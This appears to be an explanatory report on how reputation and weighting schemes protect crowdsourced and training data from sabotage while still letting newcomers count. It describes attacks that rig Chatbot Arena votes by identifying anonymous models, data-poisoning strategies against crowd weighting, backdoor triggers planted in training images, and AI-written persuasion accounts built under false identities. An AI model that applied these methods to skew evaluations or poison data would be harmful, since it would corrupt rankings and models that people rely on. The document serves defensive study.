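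Suppose five such partisans and five ordinary raters judge a note whose true helpfulness is 0.5. Once the algorithm has removed the effects of viewpoint and leniency, the partisans' ratings pull the estimate towards 0. With equal weights, the estimate is about 0.25, already below the 0.4 that the note needs. The new weights lower it to about 0.15.

The method catches the reverser, but it gives an even lower weight to the statistician, who is honest and has noticed something everyone else missed. Her disagreement is unrelated to political sides, so the viewpoint scale can't account for it and the algorithm treats it as noise. The method therefore protects only dissenters whose disagreement follows the scale.

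Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, identify the partisan problem. They point out that a partisan with predictable ratings looks reliable in any model that equates consistency with quality, and they count a similar form of inverse-variance weighting among the natural fixes that fail. Their own method gives each rater a sensitivity sᵤ, which multiplies the note's helpfulness:

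predicted rating = μ + hᵤ + sᵤ × iₙ + fᵤ × gₙ

The partisan's ratings don't change with a note's quality, so the estimated sensitivity is close to 0 and the partisan has almost no influence on the helpfulness score. In the example with five partisans, the estimate would return to roughly 0.5.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard algorithm's accuracy. They had no independent record of which notes were good, so this accuracy can't mean agreement with the facts. In artificial data with known good and bad raters, a randomly chosen good rater had higher sensitivity than a randomly chosen bad one at least 94% of the time.

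The method still estimates helpfulness from everyone's ratings. If notes with faulty statistics are popular, the statistician's ratings will track those estimates less closely and she may lose influence again. The algorithm removes the effect of political loyalty, but it still weights contributors by their agreement with the crowd.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

People who collect preference data can test whether a contributor is consistent, without relying on a consensus, by asking them the same question twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repetitions in PRISM, where people score the answers of AI models, and PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rate how harmful requests are on a scale from 0 to 100. They found that 20% of the pairs of ratings in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent, meaning that one person's scores for two very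 similar items differed by at least 15 points.

Some of the contradictions are hard to defend. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to three short greetings a model wrote in reply to "Hello". Another gave 100 to one request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a second that differed only in wording.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Annotators who were more consistent than average gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the rest, so a model trained on the filtered data would presumably refuse more requests.

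The argument for removal is that an answer that changes between occasions doesn't express a preference, so a model trained on it learns noise. Because the noise leans towards leniency, adding more annotators of the same kind won't average it out. Ghafouri and colleagues say the contradictions persist even among people who pass attention checks, and they found no personal characteristics that a developer could use to screen out such annotators beforehand. Unlike Rating Impact, the test is also fair to dissenters, because someone who disagrees with everyone else but gives the same answer each time passes it.

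However, nobody knows which version of the 18.6% is right, because harm ratings have no answer key. The reversals show that the choice of annotators matters, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether filtering produces a better reward model is still an open question.

The link between consistency and strictness may also come partly from the rating scale. An annotator who rates every dangerous request 100 is always consistent, while one who rates one request 60 and another 80 counts as inconsistent, despite considering both harmful. If most requests in the set are plainly dangerous, strict annotators will look more consistent for this reason alone, and removing the less consistent ones will discard people who make finer distinctions.

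Only three of the seven pairs of requests in the PluriHarms analysis were equivalent. In the other four, one request was more harmful than the other, so different ratings were correct. On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The paper's totals are also hard to reconcile. Its detailed breakdown implies that about 370 of the 673 pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points, but the figure in its summary is 240.

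Removing an annotator is also a blunt response to some causes of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that can seem either balanced or evasive. They recommend interpreting such scores with caution, but accept that a person who prefers one answer 75% of the time has a weak preference that a model can learn from. Dropping only the question about "Hello" would remove a meaningless item and keep the annotator's other answers.

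The test is a weak defence against sabotage because it was not built to detect lying, though it can find people who have no stable opinion. A saboteur who rates every dangerous request 0 is consistent and passes, while an honest person who is unsure may fail.

### Honest participants with unusual data

In federated learning, a dissenter may be an honest hospital whose patients differ from those of the other participants. Its model updates then lie far from theirs because it trains on different data.

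This can make a model less accurate. In Karimireddy and colleagues' digit test, with no saboteurs, taking the median of each parameter produced a model about 17 percentage points less accurate when participants held different digits than when their data were similar.

Scoring steadiness wouldn't solve this. A hospital that treats a rare disease will push the model in a similar direction every round, and so will a saboteur planting a backdoor. A server with its own labelled scans of the disease could check whether the hospital's updates helped the model recognise it. A good result would support keeping the updates, although it wouldn't rule out a hidden backdoor. But the hospital may be the only participant with such scans.

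## How are reputation scores gamed?

People game reputation scores by faking a good record, escaping a bad one, or earning a good one honestly and then abusing it. Defences that flag unusual behaviour stop crude attacks, but a careful attacker can imitate ordinary contributors.

The table sorts the attacks by the weakness they exploit. A saboteur may combine several, for example by buying accounts and having them vote together.

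| Attack | Weakness | Warning sign | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many accounts | The operator counts accounts, not people | Accounts that act in step | Identity checks and limits on each account |
| Collusion | Scores depend on agreement with the group | The same people repeatedly reject good work or support bad work | Checks against evidence from outside the group |
| Whitewashing | A new name costs less than a bad record | New accounts that behave like removed ones | A low starting weight or one permanent pseudonym per person |
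| Bought accounts or endorsements | Standing can change hands | A burst of praise from accounts that do little else, or a sudden change of habits | Discounting suspect endorsements and rechecking identity |
| Good behaviour, then betrayal | A score describes the past | Errors that begin late or cluster on a few topics | Checks that continue however high the score |

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

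Chatbot Arena hides the names of the two models until after the vote, which makes it harder to vote for a favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and four universities could still tell, with more than 95% accuracy, whether a particular model had written an answer. They then added biased votes to an offline copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes.

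Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 biased votes. Moving the 129th-ranked model up four places took only 381, because low-ranked models have fewer genuine votes. To cast those votes, the attacker would have to start about 206,000 comparisons in the first case and 24,000 in the second, because the site picks models largely at random and the model being promoted rarely appears.

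Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can avoid much of the wait for their favoured model to appear. The site calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the favoured model's rank. With 20,000 rigged votes, an attacker who used every comparison raised a model by about ten places on average, while one who intervened only when the favoured model appeared raised it by four.

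Both teams worked offline, but *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a small test on the live site in October 2024. A program sent 100 queries, got past the site's bot checks and voted, choosing only ties to avoid distorting the ranking. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking. None of these tests trained a model on rigged votes, so they don't show how much such votes would harm one.

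The Google and university researchers also estimated what an attack would cost:

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of software to identify the models

Without any defences, an attacker needs only one account and spends about $440, almost all of it on software. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, and limiting votes per account increases the number of accounts needed. Rejecting repeated questions would add about $2.20 per action, or about $453,000 for 206,000 comparisons, because the attacker would have to adapt the software to each new question. But Min and colleagues found that their software could recognise models from their answers to unfamiliar questions, so the actual added cost may be much lower.

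Other defences are based on how people vote. Suspending users who gave the same response many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack. Both teams also tested a check that compares a user's votes with typical ones. The check caught attackers who voted at random when their favourite was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. The operator could expose such copying by publishing a slightly altered ranking, but this would give honest readers a less accurate ranking.

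Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes with unlikely results. The strictest setting removed any win by a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, based on its past results. Their best attacks still raised the model they were promoting by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the mildest setting. The filter would also discard honest votes for a new model that is better than its first results suggest, which would help entrench the models above it.

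### A minority that shifts the consensus

Community Notes filters out raters who often disagree with a note's final status, but this works only if the first round of scoring gets most of the statuses right.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some raters deliberately vote against good notes. They ran X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. They assigned each note a true helpfulness and a viewpoint, and each rater a viewpoint and a degree of leniency. They adjusted the simulation until the mix of ratings matched X's, at about 60% "Helpful" and 37% "Not Helpful". Because they knew each note's true helpfulness, they could count the algorithm's mistakes, which nobody can do reliably with real notes.

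The bad raters rated notes honestly when the notes did not deserve publication, but swapped "Helpful" and "Not Helpful" when they did. While such raters were rare, the filter missed some of them, but they did little harm. As their number grew, the filter removed them effectively, until it failed when they reached about 12% of all raters, even though they were not coordinating with one another. Beyond that point, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. When the bad raters swapped their votes only about 70% of the time, the filter failed once they exceeded 20% of all raters.

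A simplified calculation shows how a small minority can do this. Suppose the overall average rating is 0.4, as in the earlier example, and 90% of honest raters call a note helpful. Its helpfulness score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so X publishes it. If 12% of the raters are bad and all vote against it, approval falls to 0.88 × 0.9 = 79%, and the score falls to 0.39, just short of the required 0.4. The note loses its "Helpful" status, so the votes against it no longer count as mistakes. If this happens to enough notes, the bad raters have too few mistakes on record for the filter to remove them.

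Bad raters who attacked notes from only one side had to make up a larger share of all raters, about 20%, but could then suppress every helpful note on that side while hardly affecting the other. The share of targeted notes published fell from about 20% to 1%. An operator could watch for such a drop, but would need a reliable way to tell which side each note was on, and the attack makes the algorithm's own estimates less accurate. When honest raters were polarised or chose notes by viewpoint, the share of bad raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes could fall as low as 5%.

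The algorithm made many mistakes even without sabotage. Truong and colleagues say in one place that it left 30–40% of helpful notes unpublished under the most favourable conditions, and in another that the figure was above 40% throughout. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. Sparse ratings may explain much of the error, although the notes also varied by different amounts in the two tests.

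The simulation leaves out several things that could make an attack on X harder. Its bad raters recognise every helpful note and don't have to get accounts admitted to the programme, its honest raters never notice the attack, and X's staff never step in. The simulation also reduces each person's viewpoint to a single number, as the algorithm does, and doesn't estimate how many bad raters X has.

In X's data, 12% of the 1.15 million raters would be about 138,000 accounts. But the average note had only 71 ratings, so a much smaller group could make up 12% of the raters on a few chosen notes. Truong and colleagues did not test this, because they scattered the bad raters at random. As a possible defence, they suggest looking for raters who undervalue published notes. This defence would have a similar weakness if bad raters already controlled which notes X published.

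### Throwaway accounts and bought stars

GitHub stars are for sale at $0.10 to $2.00 each. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the site's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two signs of fake stars: accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else, and groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within a short time.

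Researchers found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on GitHub. In July 2024, the worst month, about 17% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars appeared to have run a fake star campaign. Public records can't prove that any particular star is fake, but by January 2025, 90% of the suspected repositories and 57% of the suspected accounts were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of repositories and 4% of accounts in random samples.

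About a third of the accounts in these campaigns fitted the single-repository pattern. Threatening their owners with a bad reputation is pointless because they have already abandoned the accounts. Whitewashing is hard to punish for the same reason, so Friedman and Resnick's dues and entry fees apply to newcomers from the start.

The accounts that worked in groups are harder to deal with because they stayed active about as long as ordinary users. Hao He and colleagues suggest that GitHub could give more weight to stars from active or authentic users. This would use one reputation signal to protect another, and sellers could respond by making their accounts look more active.

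Fake stars attracted little genuine interest. A 1% increase in fake stars was followed the next month by a 0.07% increase in real ones, about a fifth of the increase that followed the same rise in real stars. This gain lasted less than two months, after which repositories with more fake stars tended to gain fewer real ones. These are correlations, and developers who buy stars may also run less appealing projects.

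Two months could be long enough to affect training data, because a dataset builder may copy popular repositories on a single day. The SantaCoder filter required only five stars, which a buyer could get for a few dollars. Hao He and colleagues did not check whether any of the suspected repositories had entered a training set.

### Good answers as cover

A saboteur can also work honestly on most tasks and cheat on a few. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, gave an early demonstration of this against methods that weight workers by how close they are to the group's estimates. One such method uses the rule

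weight = ln(total squared distance of all workers / squared distance of this worker)

If the total distance is 1,000, an honest worker with a distance of 100 gets a weight of 2.30. A saboteur who stays closer to the group on most tasks, with a distance of 50, gets a weight of 3.00 and has more influence than the honest worker on the remaining tasks.

Fang and colleagues wrote an algorithm that chose malicious workers' answers to move selected estimates as far as possible. Where it had little chance of moving an estimate, it made them agree with everyone else, which raised their weights for other tasks. When 20% of the workers were malicious, they ended up with higher weights than the normal workers, so the weighting strengthened the attack, as it did with ANML's faked credentials.

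In one dataset, 38 people had rated the emotion in short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. When malicious workers made up 10% of the workforce, the targeted estimates typically moved about 9.7 points from their values before the attack, which may themselves have been wrong. (The paper's figure of 93.69 is the average squared change.) The strongest version of the attack assumed that the saboteurs could see every honest answer. They did less damage when they could see only some.

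Fang and colleagues tested two defences:

- **Median of groups:** The operator sorts the answers to each question by size, divides them into groups, calculates a weighted average for each group and takes the median of those averages. This limits the effect of extreme answers, but it still left an error of about 3.8 degrees in a set of temperature forecasts when 30% of the workers were malicious.
- **Removing influential workers:** The operator removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. This reduced the error further, but the operator had to know that an attack was happening and how many workers were malicious. It could also remove an honest expert whose answers differ from everyone else's.

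### The xz Utils backdoor

The best-known case of trust built over years and then abused involved software, not training data. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to xz Utils, a set of file compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. One volunteer had maintained the project largely alone. Other accounts, which investigators now suspect were fake, complained about slow progress and urged the volunteer to accept help. Jia Tan gradually gained authority to publish new versions.

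In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of affected servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it the following month while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached some test versions of Linux but few of the stable versions that most servers use. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

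A reputation score would have rated Jia Tan highly until the backdoor was discovered, because most of the earlier work was useful. Even afterwards, a score based on the whole record might hardly change. Under the log-odds rule with a Beta(1, 1) prior, 500 right answers and no wrong ones give a weight of ln(501) = 6.22. One wrong answer lowers it by 11%, to ln(501 / 2) = 5.52, whether the answer was a mistake or an attack.

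Freund found the backdoor by investigating what the software did rather than who had written it. Similar checks could protect training data if operators kept testing the work of their most trusted contributors. A poisoned label or document would be harder to catch, because it may have no visible effect until after training.

He and colleagues found no evidence of fake stars in attacks like the one on xz Utils. They did find a milder case, in which the owner of a seemingly ordinary machine learning project with almost 200 suspected fake stars added a link to malicious software six months after creating the repository.

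### Records built by AI

Jia Tan's record took more than two years of skilled work to build. With AI systems, some records could take much less work, because these systems can produce acceptable contributions quickly and under many names.

In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had spent months using accounts there to post more than 1,000 AI-written comments, some under false identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor. Members of the forum award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and the accounts had collected more than 100. The researchers said they had reviewed each comment before posting it, but the AI had written comments good enough to earn a reputation among users who didn't know about it.

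AI accounts can also do well when they are known to be AI. Purnell found that X displayed AI-written Community Notes about twice as often as human-written ones. The 2023 Mechanical Turk study suggests that paid workers may also use AI to build their records.

These cases undermine the assumption that a long record of good work must have taken a person a long time, though none of them was an attack on training data. Operators can look for accounts that produce more work than one person plausibly could, but an attacker can avoid detection by spreading the work over more accounts. Identity checks would make that harder because AI can't supply a new verified person for each account, although real people might rent out their identities.

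### When betrayal pays

A reputation score deters a planned attack on financial grounds only if

cost of building the record > chance of success × gain from the attack

Suppose an attack needs 100 accounts with full weight, each account needs 200 right answers, and success would be worth $10,000. A person who spends a minute on each answer and values their time at $15 an hour spends $50 per account, or $5,000 altogether. The attack pays if it has more than a 50% chance of success. If an AI system can produce each answer for one cent, the accounts cost $200 altogether, and the attack pays if it has more than a 2% chance of success.

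Doubling the requirement to 400 answers would only raise the AI-assisted attacker's break-even chance from 2% to 4%, and honest newcomers would have to do twice as much work before their answers counted fully. On a paid platform, a longer probation may cost the attacker nothing, because the wages can cover the cost of building the record.

Contributors who already have a good record can't recover the effort they put into it, so they have a reason to stay honest only if they would lose something by cheating, such as future income or influence. A contributor who plans to leave has less to lose and may prefer to sell the account. According to a report cited by He and colleagues, GitHub accounts are for sale as well as stars. A buyer can pay the market price for an established record instead of earning one.

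Operators also have to guess what an attack is worth to the attacker. A company selling supplements may weigh the cost against extra sales. Whoever attacked xz Utils presumably thought access to a vast number of servers justified years of work, and a protester may not expect any financial return. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concedes that it is almost impossible to completely stop a well-funded attacker, who could hire many people to cast votes that look legitimate.

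An operator can also make betrayal less profitable by limiting what established accounts can do. If the 100 accounts could cause only $1,000 in damage instead of $10,000, the AI-assisted attack would need more than a 20% chance of success to be profitable. Unlike a longer probation, this would not make newcomers wait.

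## Which designs protect the data and still let newcomers count?

A promising compromise is to let newcomers take part but limit their combined influence. The video-rating site Tournesol has used such a rule since September 2023. Most other designs are supported by proofs, simulations or arithmetic, and each is vulnerable to a different kind of sabotage.

### A shared allowance for untrusted raters

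In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) describe the platform's original design, in which only verified contributors affected a video's public score. They acknowledge that checking email domains excluded most potential contributors. Users later asked for untrusted contributors to have some influence too. Solidago, the system Tournesol now runs, divides a limited amount of influence among them.

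For each video, Solidago adds up the LipschiTrust scores of everyone who rated it and calculates

allowance = 2 + 0.1 × total trust of the video's raters

It then sets a minimum weight for that video and raises any lower weights to that level. The minimum is the highest value, up to 1, that keeps the total increase within the allowance. Raters who keep their judgement private get half the usual weight, because outsiders can't audit private ratings.

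If 20 fully trusted people have rated a video, the allowance is 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4:

| Untrusted raters | Weight of each | Combined weight | Share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 4 | 17% |

Four fake accounts can use up the whole allowance, so an attacker gains almost nothing by opening a thousand. But a large number of fake accounts also leaves honest newcomers with almost no influence. If 990 join ten honest newcomers, each honest newcomer's weight falls from 0.4 to 0.004.

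The rule lets newcomers settle close disputes. If 20 trusted raters split 11 to 9 in a simple vote, four untrusted people can turn the result into 13 to 11 for the other side, but they can't overturn a clear majority.

Videos with few trusted raters have less protection. In a simple vote, untrusted accounts can outweigh the trusted raters whenever the trusted raters' total trust is below about 2.2. If nobody trusted has rated the video, untrusted accounts have all the weight. Solidago limits the damage at a later stage, where one unit of weight can move a video's internal score by at most 0.1. On an otherwise unrated video, the untrusted accounts' allowance of 2 units can so move the displayed score by about 20 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Each video has a separate allowance, so the same few accounts can do this on many videos.

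Tournesol's preference for consensus creates another weakness. Its final score is roughly the 20th percentile of the ratings, which favours videos that nearly everyone likes. With only 20 trusted raters, that is about the fourth-lowest rating. Without the smoothing that Solidago applies, the score would drop to about the lowest trusted rating if untrusted accounts used their whole allowance of 4 on very low ratings.

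Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated users. Honest users had broadly similar tastes, saboteurs scored videos the opposite way, and every pretrusted user was honest. The tests varied the share of honest users and the limit on how far one unit of weight could move a score. With a tight limit, the scores still correlated positively with the true ones when saboteurs were in the majority. (The paper says "trustworthy users" here, apparently a slip for "untrustworthy".) A looser limit gave more accurate scores when most users were honest. An operator has to choose the limit without knowing whether most users are honest.

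The simulation didn't test what happens if a saboteur controls a pretrusted account, and its reported results didn't include how much influence honest but untrusted users had. By September 2024, the real site had more than 10,000 active users, who had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. Several active users thought Solidago interpreted their ratings better than the old system, but the team had not surveyed users systematically.

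### Extra weight for under-represented groups

In 2021, Hoang and colleagues expected Tournesol to attract too many young men who are good with technology. They proposed stronger voting rights for people from under-represented groups, which would help some newcomers directly.

A common way to set such weights is to divide a group's share of the population by its share of the raters. If women are half the population but only 20% of raters, each woman gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and each man gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which gives the two groups equal influence.

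Tournesol asks contributors to report their own demographic details, so under these weights a male saboteur could quadruple his influence by claiming to be a woman. Checking the claim would require sensitive personal data. The voting-rights formula that Tournesol published in 2024 includes no demographic adjustment.

### Influence that contributors earn by improving predictions

The influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami published in 2007, gives each rater a budget for doing harm. The operator chooses the total damage c that it will accept and the number of fake accounts n that it wants to withstand. The system then works in three steps:

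1. Every new rater starts with a budget of c/n.
2. When the rater scores an item, the system lets that rating move the prediction only as far as the budget allows if the rating turns out to be wrong.
3. When the person receiving the recommendation later rates the item, the system adds any improvement to the rater's budget or subtracts any harm.

Suppose c is 1 and n is 1,000, so a newcomer starts with a budget of 0.001. If a right rating adds as much to the budget as a wrong one would have taken away, each right rating doubles the budget, which passes 1 after ten right ratings. Because of this doubling, the unavoidable loss of honest information grows only with the logarithm of the number of fakes.

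A saboteur can build up a budget by rating honestly and then spend it all on sabotage, but the harm can exceed the earlier benefit by at most the original 0.001. This limit holds whatever share of raters is honest, under what Resnick and Sami call mild technical assumptions. People who want more influence also have a reason to rate honestly, since they earn it through accurate ratings.

Newcomers still have to wait to gain influence, and how quickly they progress depends on which items they rate. A rater earns credit only by improving a prediction, so they gain little from rating an item that others have already judged accurately. An operator could shorten the wait by sending newcomers to items with few ratings.

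The limiter counts only immediate harm, so an attacker might cause little of that while misleading the system about later ratings. Resnick and Sami left this problem open. The method also needs a later verdict on each item. To get one for training data, the operator would have to supply the right answer or test the model, and an ordinary test won't reveal a backdoor.

In Christiano's protocol, the worst-case loss per user doesn't depend on the size of the crowd, although total damage can still grow as more malicious users join.

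### Checking newcomers first

An operator can shorten probation by concentrating its checks on people with little or no record. In the earlier example, where one answer in ten is checked, a newcomer needs 200 answers to reach 84% of full weight. Checking all of the newcomer's first 20 answers would reduce that to 20.

Early checks are expensive because many newcomers soon leave. Suppose that out of 1,000 newcomers, 900 leave after two answers and the other 100 give 200 answers each:

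| | Check one in ten | Check the first 20, then one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers needed for 20 checks | 200 | 20 |
| Total checks | 2,180 | 4,700 |
| Chance of catching at least one of ten bad answers given later | 65% | 40% |

The second plan requires more than twice as many checks and is worse at catching betrayal. Going back to one check in ten after the first 20 answers would restore the 65% chance of catching it, but would require 5,600 checks. The operator should also vary which early answers it checks, because a saboteur who knows the plan can behave well for 20 answers and cheat on the 21st.

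*Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris and Waggoner, 2019) proposes a related method that pays people for the effect of their data, regardless of their record. A sponsor offers a reward and keeps a test set hidden while people contribute data, each staking one unit. The sponsor then reveals the test set, and each payment depends on how much the contribution reduced or increased the model's loss. If the reward is 100 units and a newcomer's data lowers the loss from 0.30 to 0.28, the newcomer earns about 2 units, the same as anyone else would.

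The system first records a digital fingerprint of each of the test set's 100 parts to stop the sponsor from swapping in false answers later. The sponsor must then reveal ten randomly chosen parts before anyone contributes.

This design puts newcomers on equal terms with established contributors, but someone has to supply both the money and a trustworthy test set. A saboteur can also damage a valuable model while risking only the one-unit stake.

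### Caps and decay

Decay makes old work count for less. One version multiplies a contributor's counts of right and wrong answers by 0.99 before adding each newly checked answer. The table shows the effect on Vera, the established contributor whose work got worse, and Theo, the newcomer who is as accurate as Vera is now. Both deserve a weight of 0.41.

| Further checked answers from each | Vera, whole record | Vera, with decay | Theo, with decay |
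|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.19 | 2.11 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 300 | 1.59 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

With decay, Vera's advantage has almost disappeared after 300 answers. But the score then depends on fewer answers, so it varies more by chance. For someone who is steadily right 90% of the time, the random variation is more than twice as large as with a full record of 1,000 answers. Decay also makes a saboteur's past bad answers count less over time.

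Decay by calendar time works less well with this formula because it would mostly reduce the weight of people with short records, although it is meant to weaken old reputations. If counts halve every year, a contributor with 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones who takes two years off drops only from 2.19 to 2.16. After the same break, someone with nine right and one wrong drops from 1.61 to 0.96.

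A cap, like the one in LipschiTrust, limits how much any one contributor can count, however good their record. The 2021 version of Tournesol also limited the benefit of being active, which mattered because a few contributors supplied most of the ratings. Someone who had compared a video with others three times had half the maximum influence on its score, and someone who had done so nine times had 75%.

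A cap on weights can improve or worsen the result, depending on how accurate the top scores are. Suppose an operator caps the log-odds weight at 1.39, the value for 80% accuracy. An expert who is right 99% of the time is then outvoted by two people who are each right 80% of the time, although the expert would be right in 86% of such disputes. If the expert scores 99% but is really right only 90% of the time, the two others are right in 64% of the disputes, and the cap improves the result.

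A cap also limits the damage from a single trusted contributor who turns hostile, but not from one person who owns a hundred accounts, each below the cap.

### Separate scores by subject

A good record on cooking is weak evidence of good judgement about vaccines. Hoang and colleagues proposed giving experts more voting rights within their own fields, especially on technical topics where many people hold mistaken beliefs. An operator could do this by keeping a separate record for each subject, so a newcomer who knows one subject well would not have to compete with people who earned their reputation in other subjects.

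Splitting a contributor's record by subject makes each record shorter. Someone with 90 right answers out of 100 has an overall weight of 2.11. If those answers are spread evenly over ten subjects, the weight in each is only 1.61, and in an eleventh subject it is 0. The operator could instead assume, for example, 70% accuracy at the start of a new subject, which gives a weight of 0.85.

Scoring contributors separately on each subject makes it harder to earn trust on easy questions and abuse it on important ones. But a small subject may have only one or two people with any record, who then dominate it. The operator also has to decide how to divide the subjects. Tournesol's 2024 formula does not use subject scores, although it already calculates voting rights separately for every video.

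### Refundable deposits

Harris and Waggoner also suggest a system for cases where nobody can supply a test set. Contributors pay a deposit with each labelled example they submit, and the model is trained on the example immediately. After a waiting period, such as a week, the contributor gets the deposit back if the current model's prediction matches the label. If it doesn't match, other contributors can claim shares of the deposit.

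A newcomer's data therefore has full influence from the first day, but so does a saboteur's, because the penalty comes only after the model has been trained on the bad example.

In a simulation, Harris and Waggoner trained a simple classifier of film reviews on 8% of the data. An honest contributor and a malicious one, each representing many people, then supplied the rest. The malicious one was willing to spend about twice as much on deposits but submitted data only about a sixth as often. The classifier stayed accurate and the honest contributor made a profit. This is limited evidence, since a saboteur with enough money could submit far more.

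Deposits also limit how much honest people with less money can contribute. If each label requires a $5 deposit held for a week, someone with $100 to spare can submit 20 labels a week, and someone with $10,000 can submit 2,000. Another organisation could pay newcomers' deposits and check their work itself, as Harris and Waggoner suggest, but that organisation would then decide who gets in.

The scheme also favours established contributors when it distributes forfeited deposits. Contributors receive these in proportion to how many of their examples have earned refunds, so newcomers with no refunds can't claim any.

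The greatest problem for dissenters is that the model's own predictions determine whether a label counts as correct. Contributors can play safe by submitting labels that match those predictions, which Harris and Waggoner warn could bias the model towards what it has already learned. Someone who corrects a mistake loses their deposit unless the model's prediction changes in time. Honest contributors may also lose deposits on ambiguous examples, such as "The movie is okay", which could be labelled a happy or a sad review.

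### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood means showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. It doesn't have to reveal who the person is. There are several ways to do this:

- **Meetings:** People gather in small groups at randomly chosen places, all at the same time. Nobody can attend two meetings at once.
- **Timed puzzles:** The Idena network asks everyone to solve picture puzzles within the same two-minute window. This follows Douceur's advice to test all participants at once, but it will stop working if AI systems learn to solve the puzzles.
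- **Body scans:** World ID uses a device called the Orb to scan a person's iris and check that the same iris has not registered before. The person can then use a cryptographic proof to show a website that they have registered, without revealing the scan.

If this works, thousands of fake newcomers cannot outweigh the honest ones. An operator could combine it with Tournesol's rule by keeping separate allowances for verified and unverified newcomers. With an allowance of 2 for each group, ten verified newcomers would each have a weight of 0.2, however many unverified accounts joined.

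Identity checks reduce privacy. People can't replace an iris the way they can change a stolen password, so they have to trust whoever designs the system and runs the scanner. The checks may also exclude people who live far from a scanner, lack identity documents or can't attend a meeting.

False matches also become more common as a register grows. Suppose a scanner wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A new applicant to a register of 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of a false match. With a register of ten million, a false match is almost certain, and the system would turn away a genuine newcomer.

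In 2021, Tournesol's developers knew of no reliable method that worked on a large scale. By 2026 several systems were in use, but they had no common standard, and it was still unclear how well biometric checks would work for the world's population.

### Defences that use no history

Some defences avoid the cold-start problem by ignoring contributors' past behaviour. ANML's fallback rule does this when contributors' credentials don't match their data. The steadiness weights proposed for Community Notes, however, still need a history of ratings.

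*Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) proposes a defense that requires knowing only which examples came from the same contributor. It trains a separate model for each contributor, using that person's labelled images and everyone else's images without their labels. The models then vote on new images. If one contributor has planted a backdoor, the trigger should fool only the model trained on that person's labels, and the others should outvote it.

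The team tested this with five contributors, one of whom supplied 10% of the data, all of it poisoned. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and on images containing the trigger:

| Images | Ordinary training, no trigger | Ordinary training, trigger | Separate models, no trigger | Separate models, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 9.8% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 87.3% | 12.3% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
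| Traffic signs | 93.5% | 0.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% |

The defence almost eliminated the backdoor's effect. Accuracy was also higher on two sets of ordinary images, but this may be because Dawson and colleagues used a different type of network for the separate models.

Average accuracy stayed above 92% even when three of the five contributors were malicious. But each attacker used a different trigger to produce a different wrong answer, so any one trigger fooled only one model. The team didn't test what would happen if one person controlled all three accounts and used the same trigger, which might have led three of the five models to give the same wrong answer and win the vote.

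Training one model per contributor is also impractical for a large crowd. An operator could instead divide contributors at random into five groups and train one model for each. Newcomers would count as much as anyone else in their group, but a saboteur with ten accounts would have a 99.9% chance of landing in at least three of the five. If a few poisoned examples were enough to corrupt each group's model, the attack would succeed. The method therefore needs a way to stop one person from using many accounts.

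### Measuring protection and openness

An operator can compare designs by attacking a copy of its system and measuring how much influence newcomers have. This example uses the ten voters from the start: four established contributors with a score of 0.9 and six newcomers with 0.3. A reviewer checks some of their recent answers without seeing names or scores. The established contributors are right 90%, 90%, 90% and 70% of the time, and the newcomers 90%, 80%, 80%, 70%, 70% and 60%.

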